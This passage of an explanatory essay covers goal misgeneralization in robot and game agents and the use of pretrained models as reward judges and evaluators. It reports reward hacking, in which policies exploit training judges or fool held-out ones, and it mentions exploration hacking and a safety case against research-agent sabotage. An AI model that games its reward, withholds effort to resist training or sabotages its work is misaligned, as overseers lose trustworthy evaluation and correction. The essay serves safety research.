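Even very large collections of robot data may not happen to vary enough to remove proxy goals. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million recordings from many separate projects. When they asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The collection included both tasks, but they came from different projects.

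Each project tends to have its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks. A policy can therefore use the background to recognize the project, and the project to guess the task. Xing and colleagues measure such a link by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two factors are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other. Let $u$ be something that matters for the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. For two equally large projects that share no values of $u$ or $v$, but vary the two independently within each project, they prove that

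$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ is the total entropy of $u$ and $v$ within the two projects, in bits.

If each project has one instruction and one camera angle, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has 16 equally common instructions and 16 equally common angles, $C$ is 16 and the measure falls to 0.2. But the angle still identifies the project, which rules out half of the instructions. Adding tasks within each project therefore weakens the link between angle and instruction but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the projects have to overlap, for example by recording the same tasks from the same angles.

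Pretrained rewards make it easy to add instructions, but varying the instructions only dilutes proxy goals rather than removing them. Varying the scenes takes separate work, particularly outside simulation.

### Searching for the levels that matter

Engineers can vary only what they think of varying. A method that finds revealing levels by itself would be a better safeguard, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied one. It is based on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

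$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels chosen by an adversary, an algorithm that tries to maximize regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The mouse then trains in the levels where its habit fails.

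Their Theorem 2 states that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum has a return after deployment within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment.

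This is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary training offers. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 0.02, a policy from ordinary training could lose more than 0.72 after deployment, whereas minimax regret limits the loss to 0.02, however rare the distinguishing levels are.

The guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can choose. In the room with three corners, the word-to-corner policy has a regret of 1 when the instruction names the key and the key has swapped places with the ball. An adversary that can move objects would quickly find this level. If it can change only the instruction and the colour of the walls, the policy has zero regret on every available level, so the theorem holds even though the policy still follows the proxy.

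### How well did the search work?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions in the mazes with cheese, dishes, keys and chests. One samples levels from the ordinary training mix, keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps to produce similar ones.

Both need an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two estimates. The ideal one used an algorithm to compute the best possible return in each maze. The practical one subtracted the agent's current average return from the highest return it had ever achieved in a level.

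In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the failure. All of the regret-based methods avoided it at 1%, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with the ideal estimate avoided it in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

When the original training mix contains no distinguishing levels, a method that only replays sampled levels can't find any. The edits in the main experiments couldn't create any either. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure.

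However, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests when it used the practical estimate. An agent that collects every key rarely earns much in a distinguishing level, because the level has only three chests. If the agent has never opened more than one chest in some level, the highest return recorded there is the reward for one chest. The estimated regret is then close to zero, although a better policy could have opened all three. Training shifts to other levels, and the agent keeps collecting keys. ACCEL's greater freedom to change the levels probably made the problem worse here.

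### What if the reward is wrong in those levels?

Regret-based training still needs a reliable reward in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. The mazes had exact rewards, but in a richer environment an adversary might produce scenes that no engineer had anticipated. A pretrained reward may be most useful there, because the policy can train on its scores for those scenes.

Errors in a pretrained reward would also affect which scenes the policy trains in. For example, a robot that always opens the wrong drawer has a regret of only about 0.03 under Robometer's scores in the drawer experiments. A search for high regret would skip these scenes and select ones where the robot achieves nothing, even though opening the wrong drawer is the mistake that most needs correcting.

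Scores that are too high cause a different problem, because the practical estimate of regret depends on the best return the agent has ever had in a level. A single mistaken high score raises the estimate from then on, and the method would keep returning to that level because the agent seems to be doing worse than it once did. Unless engineers check the highest scores, the search could lead the agent to the scenes where the judge is least reliable, and the judge could reward it for whatever caused the mistaken scores.

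## Can further training with a pretrained reward correct a wrong goal after deployment?

A search for levels that reveal a wrong goal can only find situations that engineers have given it the means to build, but a deployed agent can encounter others. A robot working in people's homes, for example, will eventually find a cup or drawer in a place that training didn't cover. A pretrained judge could be especially useful then, because it can score attempts for which nobody has written a reward.

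Further training with the pretrained reward can correct a wrong goal in principle, and there is a good argument that it is enough when no single mistake does much harm. There is little direct evidence. One small study in simulated mazes found an improvement. Reports on larger systems that train on their own experience mostly give success rates, which don't show which goal a system has learned.

### How the correction would work

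Suppose engineers deploy the CoinRun agent in levels where the coin can be anywhere. The agent usually runs right, past the coin, and the judge gives it 0. Running right therefore no longer earns the same reward. Sometimes the agent picks up the coin, perhaps because the coin lies in its path, and the judge gives it 10. Further training then makes the actions that led to the coin more likely.

The update needs some successes to strengthen. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast a policy improves under GRPO in a simplified model with only good and bad attempts. Let $q$ be the share of attempts in the new levels that pursue the intended goal. If the judge is perfect and $\eta$ is the learning rate,

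$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \eta\,\big[q(1-q)\big]^{3/2}.$$

Solving this equation gives the time until half of the attempts pursue the intended goal:

| Share pursuing the intended goal at the start | Time to reach half, in units of $1/\eta$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 63 |
| 0% | Never |

Rad and colleagues were writing about language models and correct answers, so their numbers are only a rough guide for a game character. But the numbers suggest that a policy that has thoroughly learned to run to the right will take much longer to correct than one that still makes detours.

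Situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy also have to be common enough. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed them in about 1% to 10% of levels, and deployment may not supply that many. Engineers can train more often on attempts with low scores, but this only helps if the judge gives low scores to attempts that pursue the proxy.

### When single failures are cheap

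In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) argues that continued training can handle distribution shift when decisions are low-stakes. Decisions are low-stakes if no small number of them matters much, and we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may behave badly for a while when situations change, but training on the new situations will correct it before the damage adds up. The main remaining difficulty is finding a good enough objective. Under this condition, stating the goal correctly nearly guarantees good behaviour, which it did not do in CoinRun.

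The formal version compares the system with an aligned one, which makes the decisions the designer would want. Let $U_t(y)$ be the total utility we can expect if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned at every later step. Write $y_t$ for what the system actually does and $y_t^*$ for what an aligned system would do. Taking the aligned action at step $t+1$ is what $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. The total loss from using the system therefore splits into a sum over single decisions:

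$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

Training can reduce each of these terms if the reward measures $U_t$ correctly. If the loss from one decision is at most $\rho$, and $k$ decisions pass before training on the latest data takes effect, the aim is for the total loss over $T$ decisions to grow no faster than $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per decision then shrinks at least as fast as $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$.

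Suppose the worst mistake causes a loss of 1 and 1,000 decisions pass before each update takes effect. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average loss is 1 after a million decisions, which guarantees nothing, and 0.1 after 100 million. With only ten decisions before each update, the bound is 0.01 after a million. Retraining quickly therefore matters as much as limiting the loss from each mistake.

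A bound of this kind is proved only for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. Christiano acknowledges that neural networks' losses aren't convex, but expects something similar to hold in practice. The low-stakes condition also excludes any system that could corrupt its own training, or take resources from people, faster than people can retrain it. Even when stakes are low, a bad objective can still make things go badly wrong through thousands of small changes if nobody, including the judge, understands what they add up to.

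Engineers may have to work hard to make the stakes low. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. The agent runs in an isolated datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the datacentre is reset. Training continues throughout deployment to stop the error rate from rising. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case this way. The case would be harder still to make for a kitchen robot, because a kitchen cannot be reset like a datacentre.

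### GPT-4 supervises a mouse

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tested whether a language model's feedback could correct a proxy goal partway through training. It used the maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse gets 10 points for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was somewhere in a region around the top-right corner. The region's size ranged from 1 (the cheese was always in the corner) to 10. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

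The mouse first trained on the ordinary reward for 50 million steps, two thirds of the full run. The researchers then paused training and showed GPT-4 Turbo samples from 300 recorded attempts, written as grids of numbers with a list of the mouse's moves. They asked it how the goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that these mazes did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

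In one published answer, GPT-4 listed eight possible problems, including changing walls and fake cheeses, with the location of the cheese second. The researchers, who already knew about the location problem, chose to follow up only that one.

Next, they built mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 attempts by the paused mouse. It reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46% of them. They formed 1,800 pairs of attempts from mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 which attempt in each pair it preferred. GPT-4 chose the attempt presented second 56% of the time, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

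They then fitted a reward model to these preferences and tested it on pairs involving mazes held back from the fitting. When the reward model scored one attempt clearly higher, GPT-4 had preferred that attempt too 95% to 97% of the time. But the reward model identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

Finally, the mouse trained for the remaining 25 million steps in its original mazes, with the fitted reward in place of the points for cheese. A control mouse trained for all 75 million steps on the ordinary reward. Both earned the maximum in the training mazes. In the test mazes, the mouse with GPT-4's reward did better than the control for seven region sizes (2 to 7, and 9) and about as well for the other three. The improvement was largest at size 4, with none at size 1.

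### Why the region size mattered

The 158 new attempts influenced the reward model, but the mouse never trained in the new mazes. At size 1, every maze it trained in still had the cheese in the corner. Even if the reward model had learned to penalise going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, that situation never arose in these mazes. A perfect judge would have the same limit in the original CoinRun levels.

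With a larger region, the cheese was sometimes away from the corner, so the fitted reward could penalise the habit of going there. The ordinary reward was also correct in those mazes, but a detour to the corner lowered the mouse's return only slightly. GPT-4's reward may have penalised the detour more. In the largest regions, going to the corner already worked poorly under the ordinary reward, and the control mouse learned to find the cheese without help.

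The researchers also tried giving the two rewards equal weight, and the result supports this account. For regions smaller than 4, equal weighting did no better than the ordinary reward alone. The researchers suggest that the penalties from GPT-4's reward were too rare and mild to matter next to 10 points for the cheese.

The study has no comparison with a reward model fitted to correct labels or to random ones, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-4's judgement. Nait El Barj and Sautory also don't report how many training runs each result is based on. They remark, when discussing small regions, that the agent always learned a location instead of a feature of the cheese, whichever way they trained it. This may not apply to the larger regions. If it does, the scores improved because the agent's habit became less rigid, and it had still not learned to look for cheese.

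The experiment was also a simulation of supervised training, with no real deployment. Researchers chose the new situations, and nothing was at stake when the mouse failed. It was harder in one respect than the correction described above, because the mouse had to improve without practising in the situations where it failed. The researchers imposed this restriction to represent cases where engineers can't change the training environment. They acknowledge that training in the new mazes would be the straightforward solution.

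### How much does an inaccurate judge matter?

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but makes a mistake with probability $e$ either way. A right outcome earns $1-e$ on average and a wrong outcome earns $e$, so the gap between them is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e.$$

A perfect judge gives a gap of 1, and a judge that flips a coin gives 0. If $e$ is above one half, the gap is negative and training makes the agent worse.

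Nait El Barj and Sautory tested GPT-4 on 100 mazes with a path drawn through each, and it correctly classified whether the path reached the cheese 77% of the time. With $e = 0.23$, the gap is 0.54. Because half of the paths reached the cheese, this holds even if GPT-4 made one kind of mistake more often than the other. The figure is only an illustration, because the mouse's reward came from comparisons between attempts, and GPT-4's accuracy at those may have differed. Still, GPT-4 could solve only 10% of such mazes, so a model can be a useful judge of a task it usually fails.

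In a basic policy gradient, a gap of 0.54 makes the expected update about half as large, and training takes about twice as long. GRPO also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which makes the effect depend on how often the agent already succeeds. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, a judge with $e = 0.23$ would slow the correction like this:

| Share of attempts pursuing the intended goal | Speed compared with a perfect judge |
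|---|---|
| 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 13% |

When only 1% of attempts succeed, the judge rewards most of the successes but also 23% of the failures, so about 30 of every 31 rewards go to failures. An inaccurate judge therefore helps least when the wrong goal is most firmly established.

Random mistakes in rewards eventually average out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty reward signals for language models and found that random mistakes mostly slow learning down. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without the flips. In a coding experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score during training was 0.89 when both error rates were 5% and 0.87 when both were 30%. But another model in the survey collapsed when 30% of its rewards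 were wrong.

Reward mistakes that the policy can learn to cause are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.

A reward model's ability to correct a wrong goal depends more on how accurately it distinguishes the intended outcome from the proxy outcome than on its average accuracy. In the drawer experiments, Robometer was 85% accurate overall but only 54% accurate for failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer. If each comparison counted as a vote, correct votes would lead incorrect ones by 70 percentage points overall, but by only 8 points for wrong-drawer failures. Training on those votes would quickly teach a robot to act instead of doing nothing, but would teach it to open the right drawer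 only very slowly.

A judge can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. The accuracy engineers measure at launch may therefore not last through months of further training.

### Failures that come too early or never come

Further training can only respond to a failure after it has happened. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees for learning by trial and error assume that every mistake is recoverable. They study the case where some are not. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is

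$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t.$$

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a low average error, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Christiano's argument is meant to secure a low average error, which is not enough when the agent must survive every step.

Further training can also fail because the policy never reaches a situation where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, or never tries the right behaviour there. If a robot always opens the top drawer when asked to open the middle one, the judge has no successful attempt to reward. Random variation in the robot's actions might eventually produce one, but it is unlikely to if success takes a long sequence of correct movements.

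A capable model might even avoid such attempts on purpose to stop training from strengthening them, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues need evidence against this for their safety case, but they say nobody currently knows how to get robust evidence.

Even a successful correction may be partial, since the agents in Brown and Young's mazes kept valuing features of their earlier goals when later training did not penalise this. A mouse that learns to find cheese in the places it encountered after deployment might still go to the corner when it can't see any cheese.

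### Asking a supervisor for help

An agent could ask for help before it fails, instead of learning from the failure afterwards. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such an agent either keeps asking its mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk shrinks towards zero. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) similarly asks when the current situation is far from those it has already asked about.

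In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end and had it play 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent, trained in levels with randomly placed coins, chose its next action. The researchers first had the agent ask when it was uncertain what to do, using five measures of uncertainty, such as a low probability for its preferred action.

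All five measures led to more coins than never asking, but the agent mostly asked too late. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, and instead asked at the right-hand wall after running past the coin, apparently because the level had not ended there as usual.

A program that detects unusual observations worked better than the five uncertainty measures, especially when it read the agent's internal state instead of the raw image. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as one using this detector, and clearly better than one using any of the uncertainty measures. Asking at random at least brings in the expert early in the level, before the agent has passed the coin.

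To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more networks in the test levels to decide when to ask. The network given the raw image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal state asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

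Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since the coin had some influence on the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. But the agent clearly did not register a coin in an unusual place as unusual. An agent that judges familiarity by its own internal state would probably also miss the change. A pretrained model that looks at the raw image might detect it, so the model could perhaps help more by deciding when to call a supervisor than by scoring the attempt afterwards.

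Getting help does not change the agent's goal. In these experiments the agent did not train on the expert's actions, and it would presumably have run past the next coin without help. The expert also always knew what to do, and asking for help had no downside, which would not be true with a busy human supervisor.

### Agents that already train on their own experience

Several recent systems implement parts of this loop. *CoachSI* (2026) notes that robots learning from experience increasingly use vision-language models as the reward model.

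In the most complete example, *SIMA 2*, Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts. The researchers tested this in ASKA, a survival game the agent had not trained on. At first the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed the threshold for success on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

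The same Gemini-based judge supplied the training scores and the test scores, so some of the improvement could come from satisfying the judge. But in a more independent test, with a person giving the instructions, the trained agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour, so its new skills are real. Neither test included a situation where a proxy goal would have made the agent act differently than the intended goal would.

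The wider evaluation came closer to testing the agent's goal on some tasks, where the researchers counted a success only if the sign of success stayed on the screen for several seconds or the agent took few further actions. This would detect an agent that runs through its target on the way to somewhere else, as the CoinRun agent sometimes did. It would not detect an agent that stops in the right place during training, but for a reason that later leads it to stop at the wrong object.

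Google DeepMind (2025) said when announcing the agent that its experience can help train the next version. This training could pass on a proxy goal along with skills if the judge scores the proxy and the intended goal alike.

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trains a pretrained model to imitate demonstrations and to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Robots are then rewarded when the predicted number falls, which lets a group of them practise with little supervision. But the reward and the policy are learned from the same demonstrations. If the cup is always on the left in those demonstrations, both could come to depend on the left side, and further practice would reinforce the mistake. The CoinRun critic made a similar error when it learned to value the wall. Broad pretraining may reduce the risk, but checking this would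 require a test with the cup on the right.

Using a separate judge avoids this problem, but the results again depend on the judge's accuracy. *Large Reward Models* (2026) collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks with real robots, then trained the robots further on the attempts that a judge model scored highly. With a specially trained judge, success rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. With an off-the-shelf judge, Qwen3-VL, success rose on two tasks but fell by 12 points on stacking a can on a cube and by 28 points on opening a drawer.

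*Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest real-world trial covered here. Sixteen two-armed robots restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes while a shared policy trained on everything they did. The reward was 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, and people could take over to correct a robot. After four hours, the average score across eight tasks was 95%. On the four longest tasks it was 91%, compared with 68% for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

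In the restocking tasks, a robot had to pick the item named in the instruction from a cluttered shelf, and the layout varied. Picking the wrong item counted as a failure, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have done badly. But the overall score doesn't distinguish between dropping the right carton and neatly shelving the wrong one, and only the second error would suggest a wrong goal.

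That difference matters when engineers decide whether to release an updated policy. The robots in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) learn from their own attempts, which raised success on held-out tests from 38.3% to 50.0%. The system adopts a new policy only if the policy improves the skills it was trained for. This check is a sensible safeguard against adopting a worse policy, but the policy that Luo and colleagues trained with Robometer's scores would have passed it despite opening the wrong drawer more often.

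## How can the learned goal be tested when the judge is itself pretrained?

A robot can open the wrong drawer more often while its success rate rises, so a test of the learned goal has to record which drawer it opened. Engineers can't watch thousands of attempts, so they increasingly use a pretrained model to check them too. If the same model or a similar one supplied the training reward, it may miss the very mistakes the robot learned from that reward.

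The test is fairly easy to design, but trusting the judge is harder. For now, nothing seems to fully replace exact checks in a simulator or human labels on a sample of attempts.

### A test with three drawers

Suppose engineers have trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In training, the cabinet always stood at the same height and the gripper always started level with the middle drawer. The engineers begin by listing proxy goals that would have earned nearly full reward, such as opening whichever drawer is at the usual height, or whichever is nearest the gripper. They then look for arrangements where these goals call for different drawers:

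| Arrangement | Open the middle drawer | Open the drawer at the usual height | Open the nearest drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Cabinet raised by one drawer, gripper beside the middle drawer | Middle | Lower | Middle |
| Cabinet as usual, gripper beside the upper drawer | Middle | Middle | Upper |
| Cabinet raised by one drawer, gripper beside the upper drawer | Middle | Lower | Upper |

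Only the last arrangement separates all three goals. In the second, a robot that always opens the nearest drawer would look correct.

The engineers also need to know whether the robot can still open the middle drawer. They could remove the other two handles, start the gripper beside the raised middle drawer and see whether the robot opens it. If it can't, a later failure may not be evidence of what its goal is.

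Finally, they run many attempts and record which drawer opened, or that none did, much as Brown and Young did with pairs of objects.

The test needs many trials. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that researchers usually compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real-world trials, which is too few to tell them apart with confidence. If a robot opens the middle drawer in 12 of 20 attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate is roughly 40% to 80%.

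### Why a low score does not show a wrong goal

Imagine that three robots take this test in the last arrangement, and each opens the middle drawer in 30% of attempts:

| | Middle | Lower (usual height) | Upper (nearest) | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 30% | 62% | 3% | 5% |
| Robot B | 30% | 4% | 3% | 63% |
| Robot C | 30% | 31% | 32% | 7% |

Robot A is capable and usually goes to the old height, so it has probably learned that proxy. Robot B mostly fails to open anything, which looks like a lack of skill. Robot C reliably opens a drawer, but apparently not any particular one, as we'd expect if it had learned to open any drawer. A judge that reports only success or failure would give all three the same score. If the judge often marked real successes as failures, it would also give a good robot a low score.

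### When the training judge also marks the test

In the drawer experiments, Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts almost as high as successes. If engineers used it to test the finished policy, many wrong-drawer attempts would pass, and the test score would rise with the training reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a training judge's marks can diverge from those of independent judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions. One judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same criteria, for evaluation only.

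At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and asked how many of them the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,c\,x}{\sum w\,c}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $c$ is 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $x$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising almost to the end of the run, so an engineer who looked only at the training judge's scores would have had no reason to stop. Meanwhile, the panel's scores levelled off, and the policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark.

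A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. Its exploitation rate on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made nearly the same mix of them. For example, both credited answers that met only one of two required conditions. A stronger judge may therefore catch most of a weak judge's mistakes but still make some of the same kinds itself.

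*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result. Policies trained with small judges all ended up with very high scores from those judges, while their scores from a larger judge kept out of training eventually fell. But a judge kept out of training can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe policies, trained with judges that reason before they answer, whose outputs also fooled the larger judge meant to catch them.

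### How accurate are judges of robot videos?

A judge that passes or fails attempts has a sensitivity, the share of real successes it passes, and a specificity, the share of real failures it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so guessing scores 0.5.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, most of them recorded on video. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts are touching, no model exceeded 0.60. Newer models may do better, but engineers would have to test them on their own tasks.

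Specialized training did not help judges outside the data they were trained on. RoboReward 8B had slightly beaten general-purpose models on its own benchmark, but it scored 0.62 here, compared with 0.68 for the model it was built from. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a judge with 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by the type of robot it was tested on most closely. That judge ranked a random success above a random failure 99% of the time for that type of robot, but 89% of the time for unfamiliar laboratories and robots, compared with 90% for the model it was built from.

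When testing goals, the kind of mistake a judge makes matters more than its average performance. Navasardyan and colleagues examined some of the errors and found that judges mostly noticed when a robot had handled the wrong object, but mostly missed slipped grasps and objects released in the wrong place. This is encouraging because many proxy goals lead to the wrong object. However, they read only a small share of the errors, and did so informally, and Robometer's trouble with drawers is a clear exception.

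Judges also tended to label attempts successful when the evidence was unclear. In one video, a robot drops an apple before reaching a bowl, but Gemma 4's output described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Longer reasoning did not fix this, because Gemma 4's wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797.

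Engineers might learn more by asking the judge "Which drawer is open?" than by asking "Did the robot open the middle drawer?" The first question doesn't suggest an answer the way the second does, and the reply also distinguishes the three robots above. They would need to check separately whether the first question gets more accurate answers.

### Correcting the pass rate

If engineers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Passes come from successes that the judge rightly passes and from failures that it wrongly passes:

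$$\text{observed pass rate} = \text{true rate}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true rate})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

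Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 62% of attempts. The true rate depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Calculation | True success rate | Real successes among 62 passes | Failures among 62 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 / 0.7 | 60% | 54 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 / 0.4 | 30% | 27 | 35 |

With the less specific judge, more than half of the passes are failures.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because it divides every sampling error by the denominator. Suppose the engineers judge 200 test attempts and estimate the judge's error rates from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points either side of 60% in the first case, and about 24 points either side of 30% in the second. The best balanced accuracy any model achieved on assembly was 0.60,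 which corresponds to a denominator of only 0.2.

The same approach works when the judge reports an outcome instead of passing or failing the attempt. The engineers need a table of how often the judge reports each drawer as open, given which drawer was really open, and they invert it instead of dividing by a single number.

### Why specificity can fall during training

Specificity is an average over the failures that a particular policy produces. If a share $f_k$ of the failures is of type $k$, and the judge rejects that type with probability $s_k$, then

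$$\text{specificity} = \sum_k f_k\, s_k.$$

A judge might reject 95% of attempts where no drawer opens but only 20% of attempts where the wrong one does. If, before training, no drawer opens in 80% of the robot's failures and the wrong one opens in the other 20%, the judge's specificity is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.80$.

Training on this judge's scores discourages inaction much more than it discourages opening the wrong drawer. If only 40% of the remaining failures leave every drawer closed, the judge's specificity becomes $0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.50$, although the judge itself has not changed. An engineer who measured specificity before training and reused that figure would report a success rate of 60% when the real rate was 30%.

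Lee and colleagues' correction allows the share of successes to differ between the labelled attempts and the test, but it assumes the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where they differ. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, marked the answers. The correction's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

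Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Using one set of judge error rates for both models put it about 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Neither model had been trained against this judge for the experiment, and a policy optimized against its judge could be even harder to evaluate. So engineers should estimate the judge's error rates on attempts by the final policy, in the same arrangements as the test.

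### Does a judge from another family help?

Testing with a judge from another developer will probably catch mistakes peculiar to the training judge, but it may miss others because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on 400 pairs of text answers, where the judges had to pick the better one. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average error rate is about as informative as that of

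$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three frontier models in the second row come from different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). Adding weaker models made the errors more independent, but the vote of the three strongest was still slightly more accurate.

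*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors, although in that study the correlation was higher for models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

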